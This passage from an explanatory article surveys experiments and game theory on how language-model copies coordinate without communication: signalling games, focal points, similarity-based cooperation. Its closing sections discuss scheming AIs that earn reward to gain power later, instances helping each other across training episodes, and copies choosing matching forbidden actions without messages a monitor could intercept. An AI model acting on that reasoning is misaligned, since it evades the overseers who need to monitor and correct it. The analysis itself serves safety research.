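| Brittle bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both players stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow tunnel | Swap ends through a gap that fits one player at a time | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix | Choose a row and a column that pay off together | 34% | 22% |
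| Permuted levers | Pull the same lever, with a different numbering for each player | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues consider coordination robust in such simple games only if failures are close to zero. By that standard, both models did well only in the tunnel and lever games.

### What each model considers natural

In the cat-or-dog game, strangers do best if Alice removes the barrier, which gives the team 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro instead signalled with the light, always using it to mean "cat", so it coordinated well with its own copies. In its reasoning, it wrote that neither code was inherently better and considered the safe 5 points. It then wrote that turning on the light usually stands for the first option, and tried for 10 points.

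Its partner in that game was GPT-5.2, which wrote that a light would naturally mean "dog" because it was an active warning. GPT-5.2 guessed wrong without considering whether to opt out.

Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same position 100 times to see how consistently it behaved. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing about the animal from the light. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about three times in four and mostly turned on the light the rest of the time.

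Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the best strategy for playing with strangers. As Alice they removed the barrier, and as Bob they opted out when they saw only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse, although it has roughly a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 14 billion for Qwen3-14B.

One possible reason why a model always turns on the light is that a text agent only has to deal with the animal it sees. "Light on" may seem a natural signal for a cat when there is a cat, and for a dog when there is a dog. Code agents have to specify both cases at once, and nearly all their programs contained a code that worked between the program's own two halves. These are their average scores in the cat-or-dog game:

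| Model | Two halves of one program | Separate programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

Gemini 3 Pro's programs were compatible with each other every time, as were GPT-5.2's, but both models' programs did badly with those of other models. Claude Opus 4.5's programs were usually incompatible with each other. Each average in the middle column comes from only three pairs of programs, so it roughly estimates how often a model's programs are compatible.

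The same problem can arise over who goes first. In the narrow tunnel, when one Claude program played both sides, the two players swapped ends in five turns, the fastest result for any model. Pairs of separate Claude programs averaged −68. Each turn lost one point, which suggests that some pairs blocked each other for a long time. Hayler and colleagues compare this to a video of two Waymo cars that hesitated at a narrow passage, each yielding to the other.

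### Labels, language and longer reasoning

Many code agents derived their signals from the order of the labels. They put "cat" before "dog" and matched the first animal with the first state of the light. Some put "on" before "off", so turning the light on meant "cat". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, which reversed the code. Translating the game can also reverse it, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) alphabetically in German.

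Text agents also behaved differently when the labels changed, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the choice was between a red light and a blue light, GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think did so less often. Qwen3-14B opted out more often as Alice, and more often still when the whole description was in German. The two small models had therefore found the best strategy for one version of the game but could not reliably recognise it in others.

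Labels can also help strangers coordinate. In the symmetrical version of Tiny Hanabi, the first player sees card 1 or card 2 and can signal with action A or C. Two ways to match the actions to the cards each score 10, and a safe action, B, scores 8. Code agents from different models mostly matched A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.53. Methods that ignore labels, such as other-play, can score only 8.

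In the original Tiny Hanabi, the payoffs make the reverse code, with A for card 2 and C for card 1, the only best solution. Some programs followed the payoffs, but others followed the alphabetical order of the labels, so the average score between models fell to 6.48.

More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points in the cat-or-dog game at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.86 at its highest. Hayler and colleagues found that with more reasoning, the smaller models were more likely to assume a shared convention that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 improved, removing the barrier in 0% of cases at its lowest setting and 74% at its highest, and Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11% at its highest setting, far below the older GPT-5.2.

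### Telling a model that its partner is identical

In another test, Hayler and colleagues told text agents that the other player was an identical instance of the same language model in a different role. This should make signalling more attractive, because a copy should have the same idea of the natural code, while a stranger may not. If a model always prefers the same code, both copies can rely on it and score 10.

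Most of the models whose results Hayler and colleagues describe became more willing to signal, but they had no consistent code to use, and coordination got worse overall. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the barrier around 50% of the time when they saw a dog, down from more than 95%. As Bob, they more often guessed the animal from the light instead of opting out.

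The information about the partner was true, and there was a sound argument for acting on it, but the models were wrong about their own behaviour. They acted as if they had a fixed idea of the natural code, but the signal they gave as Alice didn't distinguish the two animals. Having the same weights did not help, because the copies had different roles and saw different things. To coordinate, the model has to interpret signals as Bob in the same way it sends them as Alice, and nothing in the instructions ensured this.

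Copies of a language model can still share a code. Gemini 3 Pro's copies did so as text agents in the ordinary test, and the programs GPT-5.2 wrote separately nearly always agreed. GPT-5.2 might therefore do better with its copies if it had to write down the whole code before seeing the animal. A code that works between copies may also stop working after the model is updated. In a later test with four newer or unchanged models, every team with Gemini 3.1 Pro as Alice scored 5 in all its games, so Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have removed the barrier where Gemini 3 Pro would have signalled.

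Hayler and colleagues can't say how much of the failure comes from poor reasoning about the partner and how much from not recognising that no convention exists. The test also covers only one game and one way of describing the partner, even though wording alone had already changed the models' choices.

### Written principles for coordination

Zero-shot coordination allows designers to agree on a learning rule. For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose agreeing on a short text that every developer adds to the instructions. They call it a coordination-friendly definition.

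Their own version tells the model to avoid arbitrary conventions by checking whether a different, equivalent code could replace the one it chose, and whether symmetrical players could swap their assigned roles. These tests express the idea behind other-play in words, without a list of the game's symmetries.

In the cat-or-dog game, this raised text agents' average scores with their own copies from −0.75 to 5 for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 4.50 to 5 for GPT-5.2. When four models played five games in each of the 16 possible pairings, they scored 5 in every game. Examples of good play from three other games were less effective, and two of the 16 pairings still averaged −1. For programs written by different models, the principles raised the average from −0.51 to 4.46.

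Results in the other games were weaker. Among text agents, the principles reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. In the original Tiny Hanabi, GPT-5.2's failure rate rose from 10% to 18%. Code agents improved clearly only in the cat-or-dog game and in an additional lever game. They changed their programs in response to the principles but often overlooked unusual situations.

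The principles can also make agents too cautious. In the repeated signalling game, players see the reward after each round, so one round is enough to establish a code. If the first guess is right half the time and the next nine are all correct, the team averages 90 points. Always showing the answer earns 50. Without the principles, text agents came close to the higher figure or passed it, but with them they fell back on the safe option:

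| Copies of | Repeated signalling | With principles | Scrambled version | With principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 82.01 | 49.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 76.95 | 49.91 |

Off-belief learning has the same weakness in repeated games. The principles also discouraged useful conventions based on labels. In the symmetrical version of Tiny Hanabi, the average score when different models' programs played together fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the score for the safe option.

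On the brittle bridge, caution prevented collapses but caused deadlocks. If both players stay on the bridge for more than one turn in a row, it collapses and they lose 1,000 points. With the principles, the average score of Grok's teams rose from −150 to −16, so the bridge can't have collapsed in any of those 50 games. But the failure rate also rose, from 14% to 30%, because the players often waited for each other to step onto the bridge.

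Hayler and colleagues prefer such excessive caution to conventions that fail badly. This is reasonable when strangers meet only once and a mistake has serious consequences. But partners who meet repeatedly and can see the results can lose nearly half the available points by giving up on conventions.

They also searched for better principles automatically. One language model proposed changes to the text, a second wrote programs for the cat-or-dog and bridge games, and a critic revised the programs to follow the proposed text. The search ran for 20 rounds and kept texts that raised the scores of separately written programs when they played together. The selected text advises agents to prefer actions that remain reasonable under several interpretations by the partner. It is about a third as long as the original and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, though the search had used only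 programs. Across other models, it modestly improved scores between programs written by different models, but not between programs written by the same model.

Neither text helped in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. In one game, the yellow 1 was already on the table, and GPT-5.2 held another yellow 1 and a playable red 1. Gemini 3 Pro named rank 1 to get the red card played, but this hint pointed to both cards. GPT-5.2 played the yellow one, which ended the game with zero points. Human players often follow a convention that hints should only point to cards that will be played. GPT-5.2 apparently relied on this convention, which Gemini had not followed.

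### Signals with an obvious meaning

Language models do better when a signal is related to what it stands for. In the Hint-Guess game, one player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. Suppose the partner holds a red circle and a blue square, and the target is the blue square. If the first player holds a red circle and a green triangle, the triangle is the better hint, because a player who wanted the partner to choose the red circle would have shown their own red circle.

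Hayler and colleagues paired text agents from four different models in this game. They all won every time in the simpler situations, including ones like this example, and 92% of the time in the hardest type. Code agents did poorly because their programs used alphabetical order or card positions instead.

But sometimes more than one option stands out. In the additional lever game, one lever is worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and another has a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward. Both choices are sensible focal points, but a team gets nothing if one player chooses the arrow and the other chooses the higher reward.

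*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested focal points more broadly, using 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offers a choice between Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Each question comes with three instructions: pick any option, guess what a partner picked, or try to choose the same option as a partner who is trying to do the same.

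The models answered each question 90 times, 30 times for each of three random orders of the options. If k is the number of options, n the number of answers and nⱼ the number of answers that chose option j, the agreement score is

k × Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / [ n(n − 1) ]

The fraction is the probability that two answers drawn at random match. Random choices give a score of about 1, and complete agreement gives k. If six of ten answers are "Saturday night" and four are "Sunday night", the probability of a match is (30 + 12)/90, or 47%. With five options, the score is 2.33.

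Aharon and colleagues combined the answers of three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and separately those of two Qwen models with 72 billion:

| Instruction | Amsterdam: people | Llama | Qwen | Nottingham: people | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

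People rarely gave the same answer when they could pick anything, but they matched much more often when they had a reason to coordinate. The models matched about as often either way, so their scores seem to come mainly from a habit of giving the same answers, and less from adapting to a partner. Combining models from different families lowered agreement, and people did clearly better than these mixed groups on the Nottingham questions. The Llama and Qwen scores each combine several versions, so they don't measure how well identical copies agree.

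The models often chose whichever option came first. Copies that receive the same list can coordinate this way, but it fails if each copy sees the options in a different order. On one question, the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who tried to coordinate mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose the first item. When advised to choose the option most different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States.

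Aharon and colleagues also scored GPT-oss-120B on its own at three reasoning settings, and more reasoning didn't reliably improve its agreement. The model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option anyway. When asked to choose between 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime. People more often chose 2000 when they had to guess a partner's answer.

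Adding GPT-oss-120B's answers to people's answers also reduced agreement, lowering the score for the Nottingham coordination task by 0.87. Telling the model that it was from Nottingham and had a human partner from there reduced this loss to 0.49. The same kind of instruction raised agreement among the models themselves, from 2.50 to 2.66 for Llama and from 2.14 to 2.31 for Qwen. But the original instruction had described the partner as another language model, so the improvement could come from the change of partner as well as the mention of Nottingham.

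### When copies have to act differently

Choosing the same option doesn't help when each player has to do a different part of a task. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a group number-guessing game. Each agent chooses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many players there are.

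Ten copies that always guess the same number can reach only multiples of ten. If the target is 137, ten guesses of 13 add up to 130 and ten guesses of 14 add up to 140, so the group will alternate between too low and too high forever. It succeeds if seven agents choose 14 and three choose 13, but the rules don't determine which agents should choose which number.

Copies can escape this deadlock by chance, because a language model's output is normally somewhat random. In 7,150 preliminary games with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. Each additional group member lowered the odds by about 8%.

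Riedl then ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three sets of instructions. The first, plain set told agents to start by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, which encouraged them all to guess alike. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

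With personas, the agents differed more consistently in how high they guessed, and even more so when they were also told to think about the others. The choice of personas made no difference. The guesses of any three agents also gave some information about the group's next error under the third set of instructions, but not under the first two.

However, GPT-4.1's overall success rate did not differ significantly between the instructions. Riedl estimated that the third set improved success by 3.4 percentage points through better coordination, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Personas seemed to help some other models more:

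| Model | Plain instructions | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

A persona gives each copy a lasting reason to act differently from the rest, whereas random word choices may change from round to round. Thinking about the others was less clearly useful, and both Gemini and Qwen3 had lower success with it than with personas alone.

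Qwen3 also had trouble finishing its reasoning. When 8 had been too low and 9 too high, it sometimes failed to infer that the other agents had changed their guesses, and kept rereading the instructions. In other cases it inferred that the others might be changing their guesses but couldn't settle on an assumption about them. Riedl reduced the problem by telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

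## When copies can coordinate without a message

Having the same weights helps in some tasks and hurts in others, depending on whether the copies have to do the same thing, do different things, or learn something that only one of them can see. Copies of Gemini 3 Pro could rely on each other to read the light as "cat", whereas ten copies that always guess the same number can never reach a total of 137. Most of the numbers for the three cases come from arithmetic and hold for any agents that fit the assumptions, but only experiments can show how closely real models fit them.

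### Making the same choice

Suppose two copies face ten identical levers and score a point if they pull the same one. If their policy is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same action in the same situation, they match every time. They don't have to reason about each other, or even know another player exists.

Many agents, including most language models in ordinary use, instead draw each action at random from a set of probabilities. If a policy pulls lever i with probability pᵢ, two copies match with probability Σ pᵢ². With 80% on one lever and the other 20% spread evenly over the remaining nine, that is

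0.8² + 9 × (0.2/9)² = 0.640 + 0.004 = 0.644

Two copies match about 64% of the time. Larger groups match less often. Three copies all pull the favourite lever 51% of the time, and ten copies do so only 11% of the time. If the copies always took the most probable action, groups of every size would again match 100% of the time.

If an agent from another training run has a different favourite lever, the two agents match only 4% of the time, less often than two agents that choose at random. But one run in ten favours the same lever, which brings the average over all runs to exactly 10%, the same as random choice. The private convention therefore helps copies coordinate much more often, but on average it doesn't help agents from different runs.

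Aharon and colleagues likewise attribute the higher agreement within a model family to less varied answers. Models can agree in this way without understanding their partners.

### Making different choices

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of two self-driving taxis. One group needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. The team earns 2 points if the taxis split up and 1 if both make the same trip.

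Two copies of a deterministic policy with the same information always make the same trip. If each instead drives home independently with probability p, they make different trips with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, where they split up half the time and average 1.5 points. The chance of success falls quickly with more copies. If n copies have to cover n different jobs and each picks one at random, they succeed with probability n!/nⁿ, which is 22% for three copies and about 0.04% for ten.

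Changing only one taxi's policy doesn't help, because while Mobile tosses a coin, Auto's choice makes no difference to the average score. Emmons and colleagues prove a general version for games in which all players receive the same reward. If no small change to the shared policy would improve the score, then no player can improve it by changing alone, however large the change.

The proof is by contradiction. If one player could gain by switching to some action, all the players could move a tiny probability ε towards that action. The chance that exactly one of them then acts differently is proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is proportional to ε² or less. For a small enough ε, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from multiple switches, so the shared policy could have been improved.

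The taxis can do better if they change their policies in different directions. If Auto drives home 51% of the time, Mobile should always drive to work, and Auto should then always drive home. Emmons and colleagues show that, outside certain degenerate games, small changes that differ between players can improve any shared policy that has to randomise. They also generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best shared policy they found randomised in 36% to 60% of these games, depending on the size of the game.

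Copies of a policy can act differently because each responds to what it observes. If two taxis are numbered, both can run the rule "taxi 1 drives home and taxi 2 drives to work", which always succeeds. Different starting positions would also work. A private convention is useful here because the rules of the game don't determine which number should drive home. Copies follow the same convention, but a taxi from another training run might use the opposite one, and then both would make the same trip.

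If the taxis play several rounds and learn the outcome of each, they can also separate by chance. If each tosses a coin every round, they will separate within three rounds 87.5% of the time. To stay separated, they must then either both repeat their last trip or both switch, and copies will also make the same choice between those two rules.

Sometimes copies do better by all choosing the same action than by trying to split up. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 point if all of them choose action a, and slightly more if exactly one chooses b and nine choose c. Without labels, their best attempt at the second option is for each robot to choose b with probability 10% and c otherwise. Exactly one robot would then choose b only 39% of the time, so they should all choose a.

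### Learning what the other copy knows

In the cat-or-dog game, Alice sees the animal and Bob doesn't. If Bob is a copy of Alice, he can in principle work out what she would do for a cat and what she would do for a dog. But if he observes nothing that depends on her action, he has the same information in both cases and is as likely to guess "dog" in one as in the other. Because cats and dogs are equally likely, he is right half the time, even if he knows Alice's code perfectly. If dogs were more common, he could do better by always guessing "dog", whatever Alice did.

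A code becomes useful once Bob sees an effect of Alice's actions, such as a light, a discarded card or a file she leaves behind. This is communication even if nobody designed the channel for it. A light left off is also a signal if Bob knows Alice could have turned it on. The number of signals he can tell apart limits what he can learn. With four equally likely animals and one light that is on or off, no code lets him name the right animal more than half the time.

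An overseer can stop copies from passing information to each other by controlling what each of them observes, even without knowing their code. The copies can still make matching choices, because that requires no communication.

Codes also require more of a policy than matching does. Two copies in front of the same levers perform the same computation on the same input, but Alice and Bob have different inputs, and their code works only if Bob's response fits Alice's choice. Self-play training rewards that fit, but identical weights alone don't provide it. This may be why GPT-5.2 did worse in the cat-or-dog game when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical instance.

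### Different contexts, later versions and new tasks

Identical agents are rare in practice. According to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, an exact copy of a language-model agent would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Two instances of one assistant working for different people have different instructions, so they are not exact copies.

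A small calculation gives an idea of how much difference in context a code can tolerate. Suppose that something in each copy's context reverses its reading of the light with probability e, independently of the other copy. They then agree with probability

c = (1 − e)² + e²

Signalling in the cat-or-dog game earns 10c − 10(1 − c) = 20c − 10 points on average, and removing the barrier earns 5. Signalling is better only if c is above 75%, which requires e to be below about 15%. Ordinary differences in context could plausibly push e above 15%, because Hayler and colleagues changed several models' choices just by renaming the light or translating the game into German. However, they changed the whole description of the game and did not test pairs of copies that had received different descriptions.

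Updates can also break a code. Ordinary training does not reward a new version for understanding an old one unless the two play together, as in fictitious co-play. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier much less often than GPT-5.2, so the two versions differ even in how often they signal. But public releases can be many months apart and differ by much more than a few training steps. Checkpoints (saved stages of one training run) that are close together might still share a code.

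Two copies of a deterministic policy will pull the same lever in a game they have never seen, even if their choice makes no sense. But a signalling code from Hanabi doesn't define what the light means in the cat-or-dog game, so the copies would each have to invent the same new code. Gemini 3 Pro's separately written programs managed this, but Claude Opus 4.5's usually didn't. A developer therefore can't assume that copies will share a code in a new task just because they share one in a familiar task.

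### What other-play and off-belief learning change for copies

Other-play removes the reward for settling on one of several interchangeable options. When one lever differs from the rest, other-play lowers the score between copies by 0.1 points and raises the score between separately trained agents by almost 0.8.

If all ten levers are identical, other-play gives every policy the same value of 0.1, so it neither rewards nor penalises a preference for the fourth lever. If the random starting weights favour that lever, copies that see the levers in the same order can still match more often than chance. Adding an entropy bonus or building the symmetry into the network would remove this preference. Such preferences may often be too weak to matter. In the Card Alignment Game, for example, where two players try to pick the same one of five cards, other-play agents matched only at chance, even with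 their training partners.

Off-belief learning removes the hidden meaning from past actions, so a level-1 Bob learns nothing from the light even if Alice is his exact copy. But it leaves simultaneous choices as arbitrary as they are in self-play, so copies can still choose the same lever. Anyone who can repeat the derivation can work out the conventions that return at higher levels.

Copies can still coordinate under both methods, which mainly enlarge the group of agents that can do so, from the copies of one run to every agent trained by the same rule. This is useful when robots from competing firms have to share a road, but less clearly so for an overseer who worries that AI systems might coordinate against instructions. Hidden codes would disappear or become easier to work out, which should make monitoring easier, but more systems could act together without a message. This is an inference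 from how the methods work, since the Hanabi experiments measured scores and not how well an outsider could follow the play.

### Agreeing on an action and being willing to take it

In all the games so far, the players share one reward, so a player who knows the best joint action has every reason to do its part. The Prisoner's Dilemma removes this assumption. With payoffs from Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, it looks like this, with the row player's points first:

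| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players can see that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, but each gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does. So cooperation here can't be a convention in Lewis's sense, because his fourth clause requires that each member prefer to conform when the others do. Copies can use a private convention to work out which button means "cooperate", but the convention doesn't give them a reason to press it.

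Knowing that the other player is an exact copy might give a player a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes that the actions of two exact copies are logically connected, so either both cooperate and get 3 points each, or both defect and get 1 point each. Decision theories disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because it treats an agent's choice as evidence about what its copy will do. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes, and recommends defecting because neither player can influence the other.

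Kundu and colleagues extend the idea to players who are merely similar. Let b be the probability that the other player would make the same change of strategy. For two players, a shared strategy s is stable if, for every alternative s′,

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b s′ + (1 − b) s)

where u is a player's payoff, with its own strategy first, and the second entry means that the other player switches to s′ with probability b. If b is 0, this is an ordinary equilibrium. If b is 1, the players must use the shared strategy that is best for both. With the payoffs above, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 point and loses 3b on average, because the other player may switch too. Cooperation is stable once b reaches one third.

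The guarantee weakens as groups grow. Kundu and colleagues prove that a stable strategy falls short of the best shared one by at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of a player's payoff range, where n is the number of players and b is their similarity, which is the same for every pair. At 95% similarity, the shortfall is at most 5% of that range for two players and 37% for ten.

They also tested nine language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, telling them how similar the other player was on a scale from 0 to 100%. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the stated similarity rose, six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, went from always defecting to always cooperating, which they reached at a similarity between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never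 at 100%.

The models mostly explained their choices by their own payoff and rarely by the total for both players. Cooperating models tended to argue that a similar player would reach the same decision. But the experiment measured responses to a similarity score in the instructions, with ten answers for each setting, and Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. Three models cooperated at least some of the time when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models judged similarity for themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated it as very similar to their own. Some models might therefore cooperate with other models they mistake for near-copies. However, cooperation became much harder to achieve in games with more than two players.

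Oesterheld and colleagues showed that similarity can support cooperation without evidential reasoning. Two people each choose a policy to play for them. Each policy receives a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, and cooperates if the measure is at or below its threshold. In one example, the measure is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate and score 3. If one person lowers their threshold to 0.9, their policy cooperates only 80% of the time. The change also increases the measure the other policy receives, so that policy cooperates only 90% of the time. The person who lowered their threshold then averages 2.9 points instead of 3.

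Agents don't easily learn this, however. When Oesterheld and colleagues started two policies from random weights and let each in turn adapt to the other, they generally ended in mutual defection. The policies found partly cooperative solutions only after special pretraining, which taught them to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies. In Hanabi, learning reinforces an accidental tendency towards a private code because it raises the shared reward. But a player that happens to lean towards cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses points by doing so, and ordinary learning tends to remove the tendency.

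### Acting for an instance in another episode

Writers on AI safety worry that instances of a model might help each other across separate training episodes. An episode is usually one game or task. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines it more carefully as the period over which training pushes a model to improve its results. This period can be longer than the unit the designers call an episode.

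Carlsmith examines models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Such a model would have to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the episode, and believe that earning a high reward now will help it or other AI systems gain power. Because the last condition includes power for other AI systems, one instance could act on behalf of another.

The LessWrong post *non myopia stories* describes how this could happen even if each instance cares only about its own episode. Training rewards a stamp-collecting AI system each day for that day's stamps. Suppose, for example, that today's instance can give up 2 stamps so that tomorrow's gets 5 more. It might reason that yesterday's instance thinks in the same way, so if it helps tomorrow's instance, yesterday's has probably helped it. If every instance helps, each gains 3 stamps, except the first,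 which loses 2. If the probability that yesterday's instance made the same choice is b, helping appears to be worth 5b − 2 stamps, which is positive when b is above 40%.

But yesterday's choice is already settled, and the instance collects 2 more stamps today by keeping everything for itself, whatever it inherited. As the post points out, training therefore selects against this kind of help. Carlsmith similarly points out that training penalizes goals that extend beyond an episode whenever they lead a model to give up reward within it. Developers may also be able to search for situations that expose such goals and train against them.

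There are exceptions. If a model's weights stay fixed after deployment, training no longer corrects it. Training also doesn't punish a plan that involves earning a high reward, and a scheming model would earn a high reward during training. Some training set-ups reward help across episodes. In one version of the stamp example, 100 collectors learn separately, and every 50 days the program replaces the weights of the worst 50 with those of the best 50. This favours collectors that do well over the whole period, including those that sacrifice some stamps early on. The post reports that Krueger and colleagues observed such effects in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, in some cases without this kind of replacement.

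A copy-specific convention would supply only part of what these instances need. If today's instance can leave something useful in one of ten equally good places, tomorrow's has to look in the right one. This is the lever problem spread over two days, and copies that share an 80% preference for one place would solve it 64% of the time. If several instances could succeed at something forbidden only by acting together, a convention could also settle which event they treat as the signal to act. It would not make an instance care about the outcome or make sacrifices for it. Instances also could not use it to pass information between episodes unless some trace of one were visible in the other.

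The case for concern is strongest if copies share a goal that doesn't depend on who achieves it. Copies of a stamp collector that wants as many stamps as possible in the world have no conflict with each other, whereas a collector that wants as many as possible *today* has a conflict with tomorrow's instance. Copies with a shared goal are playing a team game like the one with the taxis, where they are all willing to cooperate and only need to coordinate. They can choose matching actions without exchanging anything that a monitor could intercept. Hayler and colleagues note that providers might also optimise a model for tasks in which several instances of it cooperate.

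Coordinating without a message takes several uncertain steps, and every instance has to get all of them right. The instances must share the goal, recognise that others are in the same position and settle on the same action, although their contexts differ and training may have changed the weights between one instance and the next. If ten copies each independently choose a particular signal 80% of the time, all ten choose it only 11% of the time. The models that Hayler and colleagues tested often failed at much simpler tasks, even though their instructions explained the game and asked them to coordinate. However, those models had no chance to practise, and Hanabi agents show how reliable a code between copies can become when training rewards it.
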